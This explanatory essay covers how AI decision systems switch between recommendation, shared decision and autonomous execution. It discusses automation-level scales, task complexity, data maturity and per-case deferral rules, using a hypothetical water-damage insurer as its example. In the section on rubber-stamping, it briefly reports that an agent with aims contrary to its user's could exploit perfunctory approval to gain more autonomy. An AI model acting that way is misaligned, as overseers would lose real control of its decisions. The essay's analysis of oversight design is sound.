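# Switching AI decision systems between recommendation, shared decision and autonomous execution as tasks and data change

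## What are the modes, and what counts as switching between them?

An AI decision system is software that works out what to do about a case, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a doctor should see first, or whether to pay an insurance claim. An organisation can use such a system to advise its staff, to work through cases with them, or to act without them. Adaptive autonomy is any arrangement that lets the system switch between these uses during operation. Engineers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began working on how to manage this switching in the 1970s, with aircraft cockpits in mind. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with software tools, now face a similar problem in office work and programming.

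A mode is a fixed way of dividing decisions and actions between a person and an AI system. In recommendation, the AI proposes and a person decides. In a shared decision, the person and the AI reach the decision by repeatedly responding to each other. In autonomous execution, the AI decides and acts without anyone approving the individual case.

### One insurer, three modes

In recommendation mode, an AI system proposes a decision and a person makes it. For example, a hypothetical home insurer uses an AI system for water-damage claims. A customer reports that a washing-machine hose burst and soaked her kitchen floor. The system reads her description, the photographs, the repair quote and the policy, and proposes that the insurer pay the quote in full. A claims handler can accept the proposal, change the sum or refuse payment, and the insurer pays nothing until he decides.

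In a shared decision, the person and the system each change course because of something the other supplies, and they reach an answer that neither had at the start. Suppose another customer has a stain on his ceiling. The system first attributes it to a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The handler replies that the neighbour upstairs had a bathroom refitted two weeks ago, so the system revises its estimate and requests a photograph of the pipe joint behind the new bath. The photograph shows fresh damage on top of old rot, and the handler suggests paying for the ceiling but not for the beams. The system checks that split against the policy and finds a clause that changes it slightly.

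In autonomous execution, the system approves the next burst-hose claim, sends the money and writes to the customer without involving the handler. The handler may see the payment in a log the following week, or not at all. People at the insurer agreed at some point that the system could pay claims of this kind, but no person approved this one.

### Levels, stages and roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the best-known attempt to grade such arrangements. It reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. The table's right-hand column matches each level to a mode.

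| Level | Division of work | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides without the computer's help | None |
| 2 | The computer offers options | Recommendation |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | Recommendation |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Recommendation |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Recommendation |
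| 6 | The computer selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it | Autonomous execution with a veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Autonomous execution |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports if the person asks | Autonomous execution |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | Autonomous execution |
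| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | Autonomous execution |

Level 6 is hard to classify. Suppose the insurer's system announces a payment and sends it an hour later unless the handler objects. A handler who is away for that hour hasn't approved the payment, so the case belongs under autonomous execution. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) matches its own five levels of AI autonomy to the older scale and puts level 6 in two of the five.

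The scale also has no level for a shared decision, in which the person and the computer revise each other's proposals. At every level, the computer either hands something to the person or acts.

Another weakness of describing a whole system with a single number is that most systems do several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For a water-damage claim, acquisition means collecting the photographs, the quote and the policy. Analysis means estimating the cause of the leak and the price of the repair. The decision is whether to pay, refuse or send an assessor, and the action is making the bank transfer and sending the letter.

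For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead and ask what role is left for the user. They name five, in order of rising autonomy for the agent:

- An **operator** plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an action, but it carries nothing out until the user agrees.
- A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent, can edit anything it produces, and can take over its part at any time.
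- A **consultant** gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The collaborator's role is shared decision, as is most of the consultant's, though there the agent leads. The observer's role is autonomous execution. Recommendation appears near both ends of the list. The operator receives suggestions for small steps in work they run themselves, and the approver receives a few finished proposals from an agent that otherwise runs alone. Approval therefore sits near the top of Feng and colleagues' list, which grades how much of a whole task proceeds without the user. It sits in the middle of Sheridan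 and Verplank's older scale because that scale grades who settles a single decision.

### Why the modes do not form a ladder

Moving from recommendation to shared decision, or from shared decision to autonomous execution, does not always save human effort or require a better system.

The handler may need a minute to accept a recommendation about a burst hose, but an afternoon to reach a shared decision about the stained ceiling. Feng and colleagues observe that users and agents communicate most often and most richly when the user is a collaborator, which is only the second of their five roles. An insurer that moved all its claims from recommendation to shared decision would probably need more handlers.

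Shared decision, the middle mode, also does not reliably combine the strengths of the modes on either side of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which people and automation did significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The experiment predates conversational AI by decades, and today's systems can explain and revise proposals in ways its automation could not. It is still evidence against assuming that a shared decision is a safe compromise when neither recommendation nor autonomy seems right.

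The four stages also make a single ladder of levels inadequate, because a system can have more autonomy at one stage than at another. The insurer's system might be autonomous in analysis, estimating repair costs with no human check, but not in action, because it cannot send payments. A rival insurer could do the reverse, with human assessors estimating the damage and software paying whatever sum they enter. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens combines level and stage into one quantity, the "degree of automation", which rises when the machine has more authority or when its authority reaches later stages. This quantity can compare a system with a more automated version of itself, but it doesn't clearly rank the two insurers, because each has automated what the other left to people.

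Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would behave in each of the five roles. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or safely let a fairly weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Capability still limits which modes are sensible, but a system that moves from autonomous execution back to recommendation has not necessarily become worse. Switching depends on the same system being usable in more than one mode.

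The mode in practice can also differ from the mode on paper. If a handler clicks "accept" on hundreds of proposals a day without opening the files, the system is formally in recommendation mode but in effect makes the decisions. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver's role, and add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit it to gain more autonomy. This kind of shift is easy to miss because no rule has changed and no one has ordered a switch.

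### Three timescales of switching

A change of mode can take place from one case to the next, in the middle of a case, or over months.

The system handles most claims alone and defers the rest. Deferral means that the AI passes a single case to a person. If the photographs are too blurred to show where the water came from, the system defers the claim and carries on with the next one.

A handover is a transfer of control from the AI to a person, or back, while a task is under way. Suppose the system has accepted a claim and ordered drying equipment when a plumber's report arrives that dates the leak to the previous winter. The handler must take over a half-finished claim, with a promise already made to the customer. A handover is harder than a deferral because the person inherits a situation the AI has shaped, and may have lost track of it while the AI was in control. Human factors researchers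 call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Over months, the insurer changes the standing arrangement. It might start with recommendation for every claim, let the system pay burst-hose claims on its own after half a year of good results, and withdraw that permission when new policy wording makes those results a poor guide to new claims. For changes on this timescale, Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", issued by an outside body, that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, or moved it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would lapse until it was renewed.

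Whether a rule counts as switching modes depends on the timescale. "Pay burst-hose claims, send the rest to a handler" changes the mode from claim to claim, but the rule itself may stay the same for years. Hasan and colleagues allow for this by defining an actor's autonomy as a function of the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so one AI system can hold different levels of authority on the same afternoon. Their proposal is conceptual, and they illustrate it on one software tool but do not test it. Retraining a model so that it makes fewer mistakes in the same mode is not a switch on any timescale, although it may be a good reason to make one.

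Every switch needs a trigger, the signal or rule that starts a change of mode. The blurred photographs, the plumber's report and the new policy wording were all triggers. A trigger can also come from the person using the system. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared triggers based on the operator's performance with triggers based on heart rate, and separately varied whether a switch transferred all of a function or only part of it. These choices are independent, so an insurer that has decided when the system should hand work to a person must still decide whether to hand over the whole claim or only the payment.

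### Who starts the change

Either the system or the user can start a change of mode. Human factors research calls system-initiated switching "adaptive" automation and user-initiated switching "adaptable" automation. *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design* (Prinzel and Kaber, 2006) uses these two terms to organise its review of the field for NASA.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a simple user-initiated design pattern for software architects called the *AI Mode Switcher*. It gives users a control that turns the AI component on or off at any time, a way to override the AI's decisions, and a fallback that returns the system to its state before the AI acted. Users can therefore decide when to use AI while the system is running, rather than having designers decide in advance. CSIRO warns that frequent switching may harm the performance of a real-time system.

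User-initiated switching also depends on people knowing when to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give any instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

System-initiated switching spares the person that judgement, but the system then has to detect when help is needed. Glenn Wilson, another contributor to Hancock and colleagues, points out that this is hardest in highly automated cockpits, where the pilot mostly watches and does little that the system can measure. He therefore favours using brain, heart and eye signals. He adds that badly timed help interferes with the operator and increases the workload it was meant to reduce. In 2013, Hancock and colleagues still counted the relative merits of system and user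 control among the field's unresolved questions.

In mixed-initiative switching, either the user or the system can start the change. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was middling, it asked the user, and if it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. The user could set the two thresholds that separated these responses, call up LookOut by clicking an icon when it had not acted, and dismiss it when it was not wanted. There was also a manual mode in which a red check mark showed when LookOut would have acted, so the user could judge its decisions before letting it act on its own. When LookOut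 could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, so a switch could be partial.

Who may start a switch is separate from how much the machine does in each mode. Sheridan (2011) revisited the field's vocabulary to distinguish such ideas in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*. LookOut could only prepare a calendar entry, but it often took the initiative, under thresholds that its user could change. An AI system that could rewrite its own switching rule would have a further kind of authority, and Hasan and colleagues reserve the power to reconfigure the collaboration for the highest of their five levels.

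### Where the idea came from

Early human factors engineers divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. They usually used Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people do better and what machines do better, and assigned each function to the better performer. Parasuraman, who wrote part of the history in Hancock and colleagues, traces the alternative to a fixed division back to the computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and dates the explicit proposals for adaptive automation to the mid-1980s.

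William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, was working on it a decade earlier. His 1975 conference paper, *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, compared static with dynamic allocation of responsibility in a simulated task of detecting and correcting failures. A year later, *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a report to NASA by Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), described a cockpit simulation for testing the idea with people. The subject flew a mapped route with a joystick while watching a row of dials for faults in the aircraft's subsystems. When a needle dropped, he typed in the subsystem's number and worked through a checklist to repair the fault. The team planned to vary the difficulty of the flying and the rate of faults, first with no computer aid and then with an aid that followed a fixed policy. They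 would then decide how an adaptive aid should behave.

They wanted one because the work arrived unevenly. They modelled pilot and computer as two very different, imperfect servers that shared one queue of tasks and communicated imperfectly, and asked when the computer should switch on or off. Two results from the queueing research they reviewed are relevant to any adaptive system. First, where switching has a cost, the best policy can use two thresholds, one queue length at which the server starts and a shorter one at which it stops. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents the constant switching that CSIRO warns about. Second, in one model with two service channels, assigning arrivals according to the current state of the queues cut costs by up to 30 percent compared with conventional static methods when the system ran close to full capacity. Well away from that point, the gain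 was insignificant.

So a fixed division of work can be adequate while conditions stay within the range it was designed for. The water-damage insurer would notice few problems with one in an ordinary month. After a severe storm, when claims arrive faster than the handlers can read them, the insurer would want the system to take on more. But storm claims may differ from the burst-hose claims that make up the system's track record. If they do, the insurer would have the most reason to rely on the system when it knew least about how well the system performs.

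## How should task complexity and data maturity affect the choice of mode?

After a storm, the water-damage insurer has to work out how hard the new claims are (task complexity) and how much it can learn from its records about the system's performance on them (data maturity). In many ordinary cases, it works to let the system run alone when tasks are simple and data are good, and to bring in a person as tasks get harder or the data get worse. The exceptions include some complex tasks that suit autonomous execution very well and some simple ones that do not suit it at all.

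### What makes a task complex

Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) describes any task by its products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues a person has to use. It derives three kinds of complexity from these elements.

Component complexity is the number of different acts and cues a task requires. A burst-hose claim requires few, since someone only has to read the description, look at the photographs, compare the quote with usual prices and check the policy. More steps bring more chances to fail. If a system gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes four steps without an error 92 percent of the time, but twenty steps only 67 percent of the time.

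Coordinative complexity is how much the parts of a task depend on each other. With the stained ceiling, the cause of the leak determined which policy clause applied, and the clause determined which repairs the insurer owed. A mistake about the cause would have led to the wrong clause and the wrong repairs, even if the system did those later steps well.

Dynamic complexity is change while the task is under way, such as the plumber's report that arrived when a claim was already half finished.

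Uncertainty is distinct from dynamism. A person doing a dynamic task may have all the current information at every moment, whereas in an uncertain task some of it is missing (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024, *When in Doubt!*).

### Why complexity pulls two ways

AI help is more useful on complex tasks because a system can collect and sort more information than a person can hold in mind. But complexity also makes AI errors harder for a person to notice and correct. Irons, Cooper and colleagues found both claims in the research they reviewed for *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024).

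Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's own experiment gives some support to the first. They asked 256 people, working in pairs, to choose the best of ten travel routes. Simple tasks had four constraints, such as fare and travel time, and complex tasks had eight. Each person chose alone, discussed the choice with their partner, received an AI's suggestion and then agreed on a joint answer. Accuracy rose from 76 percent for individual choices to 79 percent for joint ones on simple tasks, and from 55 to 62 percent on complex tasks. Some of that gain may have come from the discussion, since every pair both talked and received advice. The AI was right on two tasks out of three, so pairs with complex tasks would have done slightly better by always accepting its suggestion. Missing information lowered accuracy more than complexity did. Joint accuracy was 91 percent when pairs had exact values and 51 percent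 when they had ranges or probabilities for some constraints.

The benefit of AI help doesn't always grow with task complexity. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers three manufacturing tasks of rising complexity, with data from either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. On the easiest task, chatbot users were faster (81 seconds against 118) and more accurate (93 percent against 86). On the hardest, they were slightly slower and less accurate (47 percent against 50), but neither difference was statistically significant. The form of help matters as well as the amount, because a dashboard keeps the evidence in view while the user compares its parts, whereas a chatbot delivers it one answer at a time.

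Studies of reliance show the second pull, towards unnoticed errors. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), a trip-planning study with 258 people, found that participants relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. *Guided By AI* (2024) reports a similar tendency in data exploration, where people used AI suggestions 57 percent of the time on a hard task and 50 percent on an easy one, although the AI was less accurate on the hard task. The effect was small, and only about 3 percent of the suggestions they accepted on the hard task were irrelevant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, links the tendency to a lack of expertise in the task.

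*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) offers weaker evidence from a three-wave survey. On the survey's hardest problem, the share of participants who consulted an AI rose from 44.4 to 63.6 percent from the first wave to the third, while accuracy fell from 50.0 to 47.8 percent. Differences between the people in each wave could easily explain such a small drop.

These studies suggest that a person who only approves proposals is a weaker safeguard on complex tasks than on simple ones, yet complex tasks are where an organisation is most likely to want a safeguard. Shared decision may do better, since a handler who has helped to work out the cause of a leak has some basis for spotting a wrong conclusion about it. But the evidence for this is thin. Irons and colleagues found good guidance on when to keep a person involved, but much less on when a back-and-forth exchange is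 better than one-way advice.

### What makes data mature

Data maturity has no settled definition. The UK government's *Data Maturity Assessment for Government* applies the term to organisations and grades, for example, whether leaders value data skills and whether staff can work with data unaided. *A more viable approach to capturing data maturity*, from New Zealand's data.govt.nz, criticises a similar assessment for scoring 16 areas to one decimal place when the underlying idea is qualitative. In engineering, *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) uses the term for a progression from monitoring to understanding, predicting and deciding. Under that definition, data are most mature when a computer already uses them to make decisions, so maturity cannot be used to judge whether the computer should decide.

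The choice of mode should depend on how well the available data support a judgement of the system's reliability on the cases it now faces. Ratings of whole organisations are too broad for this purpose. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) observes that a hospital can be ready for AI in general and still lack the referral pathways or operator training that a particular system needs. Five things affect how well the data support such a judgement.

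Amount is the number of past cases whose results the organisation knows. Coverage is whether those cases include the rare kinds. Forty thousand burst-hose claims don't help the insurer assess leaks from underfloor heating. Label quality is whether the recorded results are correct. If the insurer counts a payment as correct whenever nobody complains, it will record overpayments as correct. Delay is the time until a result is known, which could be a year if only the annual audit finds overpayments. Stability is whether new cases still resemble old ones, which a storm or a new policy wording can suddenly change.

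Childhood sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how several of these can fail together. According to Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, the formal diagnosis depends partly on suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor ordered a microbiological test. Doctors order too many of these tests, so the label partly records their habits rather than the disease. Coverage is also poor, because children fall into six physiologically distinct groups and many findings from adults do not transfer. Developers also commonly mishandle delay, training models as if laboratory results were available when a nurse takes the sample. These models cannot work in real time because they depend on results that do not exist yet. Collecting more records of the same kind would not fix the labels,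 the coverage or the timing.

Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, made an early attempt to grade data sets themselves. Lawrence (2017), in *Data Readiness Levels*, proposed three bands, each with sub-levels:

- **Band C** concerns access. At the bottom, C4, are "hearsay data", which somebody believes to exist. At C1 the data are machine-readable, the legal and ethical questions have answers, and an analyst can load them.
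- **Band B** concerns faithfulness. The analyst finds out whether the data record what people think they record, how they treat missing values, and whether the method of collection introduced a bias.
- **Band A** concerns fitness for a stated task. A data set can be at A1 for predicting which customers will leave and only at B1 for predicting who will take up a special offer.

Amount, coverage and label quality fit into bands B and A. Delay and stability have no obvious place, because the bands describe a data set prepared for a project, while the data behind a running system keep arriving and changing. Even within Lawrence's scheme, though, readiness can fall. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) notes that an analyst who discovers a privacy problem may have to move a data set back to band C.

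An organisation also needs a way to combine the five parts into one judgement. *RAIL* (2026), which proposes a readiness scale for AI projects, describes a principle from Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues that overall readiness is the minimum across its dimensions. This principle also suits data maturity better than an average. A million claims with unreliable labels are immature data, as are perfectly labelled claims that predate a change in the policy.

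### Data that make a system competent, and data that show it

Developers use data to make an AI system competent, and organisations use data to find out whether it is competent. Lawrence's band A helps to explain why the same records may suit one purpose but not the other, since fitness depends on the task. The insurer's repair invoices might be excellent for teaching a system what a kitchen floor costs, but they would be nearly useless for finding out how often the system pays claims that the policy excludes, because nobody recorded which past payments were mistakes.

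General-purpose models have reduced the need for the first kind of data. An insurer can now give a policy and a set of photographs to a model that has never seen one of its claims and get a sensible proposal. Ten years ago it would have needed thousands of labelled examples to get one. But the insurer still needs cases like its own to learn how often the model will misread clause 14.

Public tests fill part of the gap, but they cover occupations unevenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tests were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of employment. Legal work made up 0.3 percent of the examples and management 1.4 percent, although most of the work in both fields is digital. An insurer would find little evidence in these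 benchmarks of how well a model applies policy exclusions.

Data that show a model's competence also remain useful after the model is replaced. The insurer can run a thousand old claims with audited results through the new model and estimate its accuracy the same day. Without such claims, it has to gather evidence from scratch for each new model, however capable the model is. How much evidence should be enough for autonomous execution has to be calculated separately.

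### Three methods for choosing a mode

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO built a scoring rubric for people who are not human factors specialists. Its 18 criteria cover the task (including Wood's three kinds of complexity), the effects on workers, and the reasons for wanting AI. An answer earns 0 points if it favours autonomous execution, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours shared decision. Most criteria count once, but high stakes and excessive workload count three times.

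They tried it on nine scientific tasks, using interviews with 24 experts about how they do these tasks. The tasks came from genome annotation (finding genes in a sequence and identifying what they do), the digitisation of biological collections, and protein crystallisation (searching for conditions that make a protein form crystals).

| Field | Task | Score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein crystallisation | Choose the first set of conditions | 30 | Recommendation |
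| Protein crystallisation | Judge whether a crystal has formed | 24 | Recommendation |
| Protein crystallisation | Choose follow-up conditions | 35 | Shared decision |
| Genome annotation | Locate genes | 35 | Shared decision |
| Genome annotation | Identify their function | 35 | Shared decision |
| Genome annotation | Check data quality | 30 | Recommendation |
| Biological collections | Photograph specimens | 16 | Autonomous execution |
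| Biological collections | Transcribe labels | 25 | Recommendation |
| Biological collections | Check transcribed data | 29 | Recommendation |

The ordering is plausible. Choosing follow-up conditions scored high because protein crystallisation is poorly understood, and photographing specimens scored low because it is routine. But the trial tested only whether the scores looked sensible. Nobody ran the nine tasks in the suggested modes to see whether they went better. The scores also depend on the scorer. Two researchers reviewed each task, gave opposite answers about 20 percent of the time, and differed by a smaller step on another 15 percent.

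The rubric also leaves out the availability of training data, which Irons and colleagues defer to a later stage of design. Its uncertainty criteria cover what the worker doesn't know about the task, but not what the organisation doesn't know about the AI. Two tasks with the same score would get the same mode even if one had ten years of audited results and the other had none.

Adding up points can also let low scores on some factors outweigh a serious risk. The rubric rated photographing specimens as a high-stakes task, yet the task received the lowest total and a recommendation for autonomous execution because its other scores were low. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some factors, such as an ethical reason to keep a person involved, may need to override the total.

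*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the research centre MIT CISR, uses a matrix with only two dimensions, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the data leave the answer, and risk is how bad a wrong answer would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. The matrix draws on interviews with executives at nine companies, and its examples come from One NZ, a telecommunications company.

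| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate. An agent selects customers for a marketing campaign. | Consequential: automate within limits, while people monitor and handle exceptions. An agent upgrades a customer's phone plan. |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: people and AI experiment together. An agent drafts campaign ideas. | Strategic: people lead. Agents advise on managing power across the network. |

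The matrix includes the stakes from the start, and it allows autonomous execution for some high-risk decisions. One NZ lets agents act for customers under a firm rule that the company must never get a price wrong, and it introduces each agent to a small group of customers first. The matrix's other dimension, ambiguity, is weaker because a decision can be ambiguous when it is complex, when the data are poor, or when people disagree about what they want, and each calls for a different response. Better records would help with poor data but not settle how One NZ should balance the reliability of its network against cost. The interviews also show which arrangements executives consider sensible, but not which led to fewer mistakes.

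Wang and colleagues replace judgement with measurement. They collected recordings of agents at work, used software to divide each one into a hierarchy of steps, and took the number of smallest steps in a task as its complexity, *k*. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the lowest success rate that a user will accept, then:

Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

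Under this method, an agent's autonomy is the highest level of task complexity at which it still succeeds often enough. For example, a user may want an agent to program a learning algorithm with at least 80 percent reliability, but agents may be less reliable than that on tasks with so many steps. The user could then divide the job into smaller tasks that agents can complete with the required reliability.

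Success rates fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents did best. The recordings date from before March 2026, so these rates are probably too low for current agents, but the method would still work on new recordings. The method's main limit is that it covers only component complexity, which matters for the advice to divide the work. The insurer could have an agent check the cause of a leak, the policy clause and the repair quote as separate jobs, but each job depends on the answer to the one before, and a person would have to combine the results.

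The formula also picks the highest level that passes, even if a lower one fails. This could happen, because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. An agent could therefore pass at level 8 and fail at level 3. A cautious user would work up from the lowest level and stop at the first one that fails. The calculation also needs a success rate for every level, which is available only if someone records the outcomes.

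### A grid of complexity and data maturity

None of the three methods separates task complexity from data maturity. A grid with one on each axis gives a starting point for each kind of task.

| | Mature data | Immature data |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple task** | Autonomous execution. Burst-hose claims in an ordinary year. | Recommendation. Burst-hose claims just after a change in the policy. |
| **Complex task** | Autonomous execution for the kinds of case with a good enough record, recommendation for the rest. Leaks through several rooms, with years of audited settlements. | Shared decision, led by the person. Storm damage to old houses. |

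With a simple task and immature data, recommendation works well because the handler can check a proposal in a minute, and each check adds a case with a known result. After some months, these cases may move the task to the left-hand column. With a complex task and mature data, the insurer knows which kinds of claim the system gets wrong and can tell the handler where to look, which offsets some of the difficulty people have in noticing errors on complex tasks. With a complex task and immature data, the handler can't catch mistakes from the records or a quick look, so they have to take part in the reasoning.

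Task complexity and data maturity are linked. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claim can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. A complex task therefore needs far more data for the same coverage, and much complex work will never reach the left-hand column.

### Where the grid goes wrong

A simple task can lack outcome data. For example, the insurer's system rejects a claim as fraudulent if the customer bought the policy less than two weeks before the leak. Few customers appeal, so the insurer almost never learns which rejections were wrong. The grid places this task under recommendation, but a handler who approves the rejections can't tell which are wrong either, so his review takes time and adds very little accuracy. It is better to investigate a random sample of the flagged claims thoroughly, which produces the missing outcomes.

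Transcribing museum specimen labels may also have no record of past results, but anyone can compare the text with the photograph. A curator could check a few hundred transcriptions in a day and then let the system continue alone. The two tasks belong in the same cell of the grid but differ in how easily people can check the results.

Some aids meant to help people check an AI's answers make them worse at it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify answers that an AI had drawn from a document. AI-written explanations saved time but led people to rely on the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. Showing the relevant passages was a better compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, and showing the whole document may be best for complex ones.

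The board game Go is a complex task with unlimited data. A game takes hundreds of moves, and a move's importance can depend on another made fifty turns later. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. A rule that kept a person involved in every complex task would be wrong here, because the person would probably make the play worse. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which compared people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. The combination outperformed people by about half a standard deviation where people were better alone, but did worse than the AI by about the same amount where the AI was better alone.

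Go suggests that complexity is a reason to limit autonomy mainly because it usually makes evidence scarce. But few tasks resemble Go, where the rules never change, a computer can simulate them exactly, and every game ends with a clear result. The insurer could simulate a million storm claims, but that would only test the system against the insurer's own assumptions about storms.

The hardest case for the grid is a simple task with irreversible consequences. Suppose the system decides whether a contractor may tear out a wet kitchen at once or must wait for an assessor. The task is simple and the insurer has thousands of audited examples, so the decision falls under autonomous execution in the grid. But unlike an overpayment, which the insurer can reclaim, a wrong approval cannot be undone, because the insurer cannot inspect a kitchen that has gone to the dump. Afroogh and colleagues argue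 that dispensing medication needs strict human oversight even though the task is simple and errors are rare.

One NZ's agents seem to contradict this, since they act alone on decisions that MIT CISR classes as high-risk. The difference is probably that their mistakes can be reversed. A company can correct a mistaken phone upgrade with an apology and a refund, which isn't possible after a pharmacist gives a patient the wrong dose. It is therefore better to assess the size of a possible harm separately from the difficulty of reversing it, whereas the MIT CISR matrix combines the two.

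Higher stakes do not consistently call for more or less help from AI. Afroogh and colleagues report an analysis of medical care by Dai and Singh, in which AI was best used to screen low-risk patients before they saw a specialist, and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients after the specialist had seen them. For some patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty was greatest, it was best not to use AI at all.

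Organisations should therefore consider stakes, reversibility and ease of checking before they use the grid, and any of these should be able to override its result. If an error would be serious and permanent, a person should approve the action even when the system has an excellent record, provided that the person can properly check it. If nobody can, approval offers no protection, and the organisation should first try to make the action reversible, or else leave the AI out. The grid is useful for the remaining tasks.

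An override may apply to only one part of a task. In the museum, the risk presumably lies in handling fragile specimens, since anyone can retake a bad photograph. The system could operate the camera on its own while a curator continued to move the specimens.

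## How can a system choose the mode for a single case?

The grid of complexity and data maturity assigns a mode to each kind of task, but claims of the same kind can differ greatly. One burst-hose claim may come with sharp photographs and an ordinary quote, while another comes with a dark picture and a quote three times as high. A system can choose a mode for each claim by estimating the cost of each mode, including the handler's time and any remaining mistakes.

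### When to pass a case on

The simplest choice is between answering and declining to answer. In 1970 Chow, who had earlier worked on machines that recognise characters, published the best rule for making it. Passing a case on costs a fixed amount *c*, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The expected cost of answering, on the same scale, is the probability of being wrong. The system should therefore answer only when that probability is below *c*. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write the rule in terms of the probability of being right:

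Answer if max P(*y* | *x*) > 1 − *c*; otherwise pass the case on.

Here *x* is the case, *y* is a possible answer, and the maximum is the probability of the likeliest answer. Suppose a mistake costs the insurer 200 euros and an outside assessor, who is never wrong, charges 40 euros. Then *c* is 0.2, and the system should settle a claim itself only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter how far the probability is above the threshold, since 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same action. A system can therefore learn which side of the threshold a case falls on without learning to estimate probabilities in general.

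*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, if the insurer's system tended to overstate its confidence in refusals, the insurer could require 95 percent confidence for a refusal and 80 percent for a payment.

A system may also need to pass a case on because it is unfamiliar, even when the predicted probability is high. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A ceiling stain that could come from an old leak or a new one is ambiguous. A flood from a burst aquarium is novel if the training data include no such case. The system may treat the aquarium claim as a burst hose with very high confidence, so Chow's rule would let it through. Catching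 it takes a separate check of whether the claim resembles those in the training data.

### When the person can also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every case handed to a person, but a claims handler makes more mistakes on some claims than on others. Learning-to-defer methods account for this. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly*, using the example of a skin cancer detection system that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should decide them itself, even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's rule is a special case of their method, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

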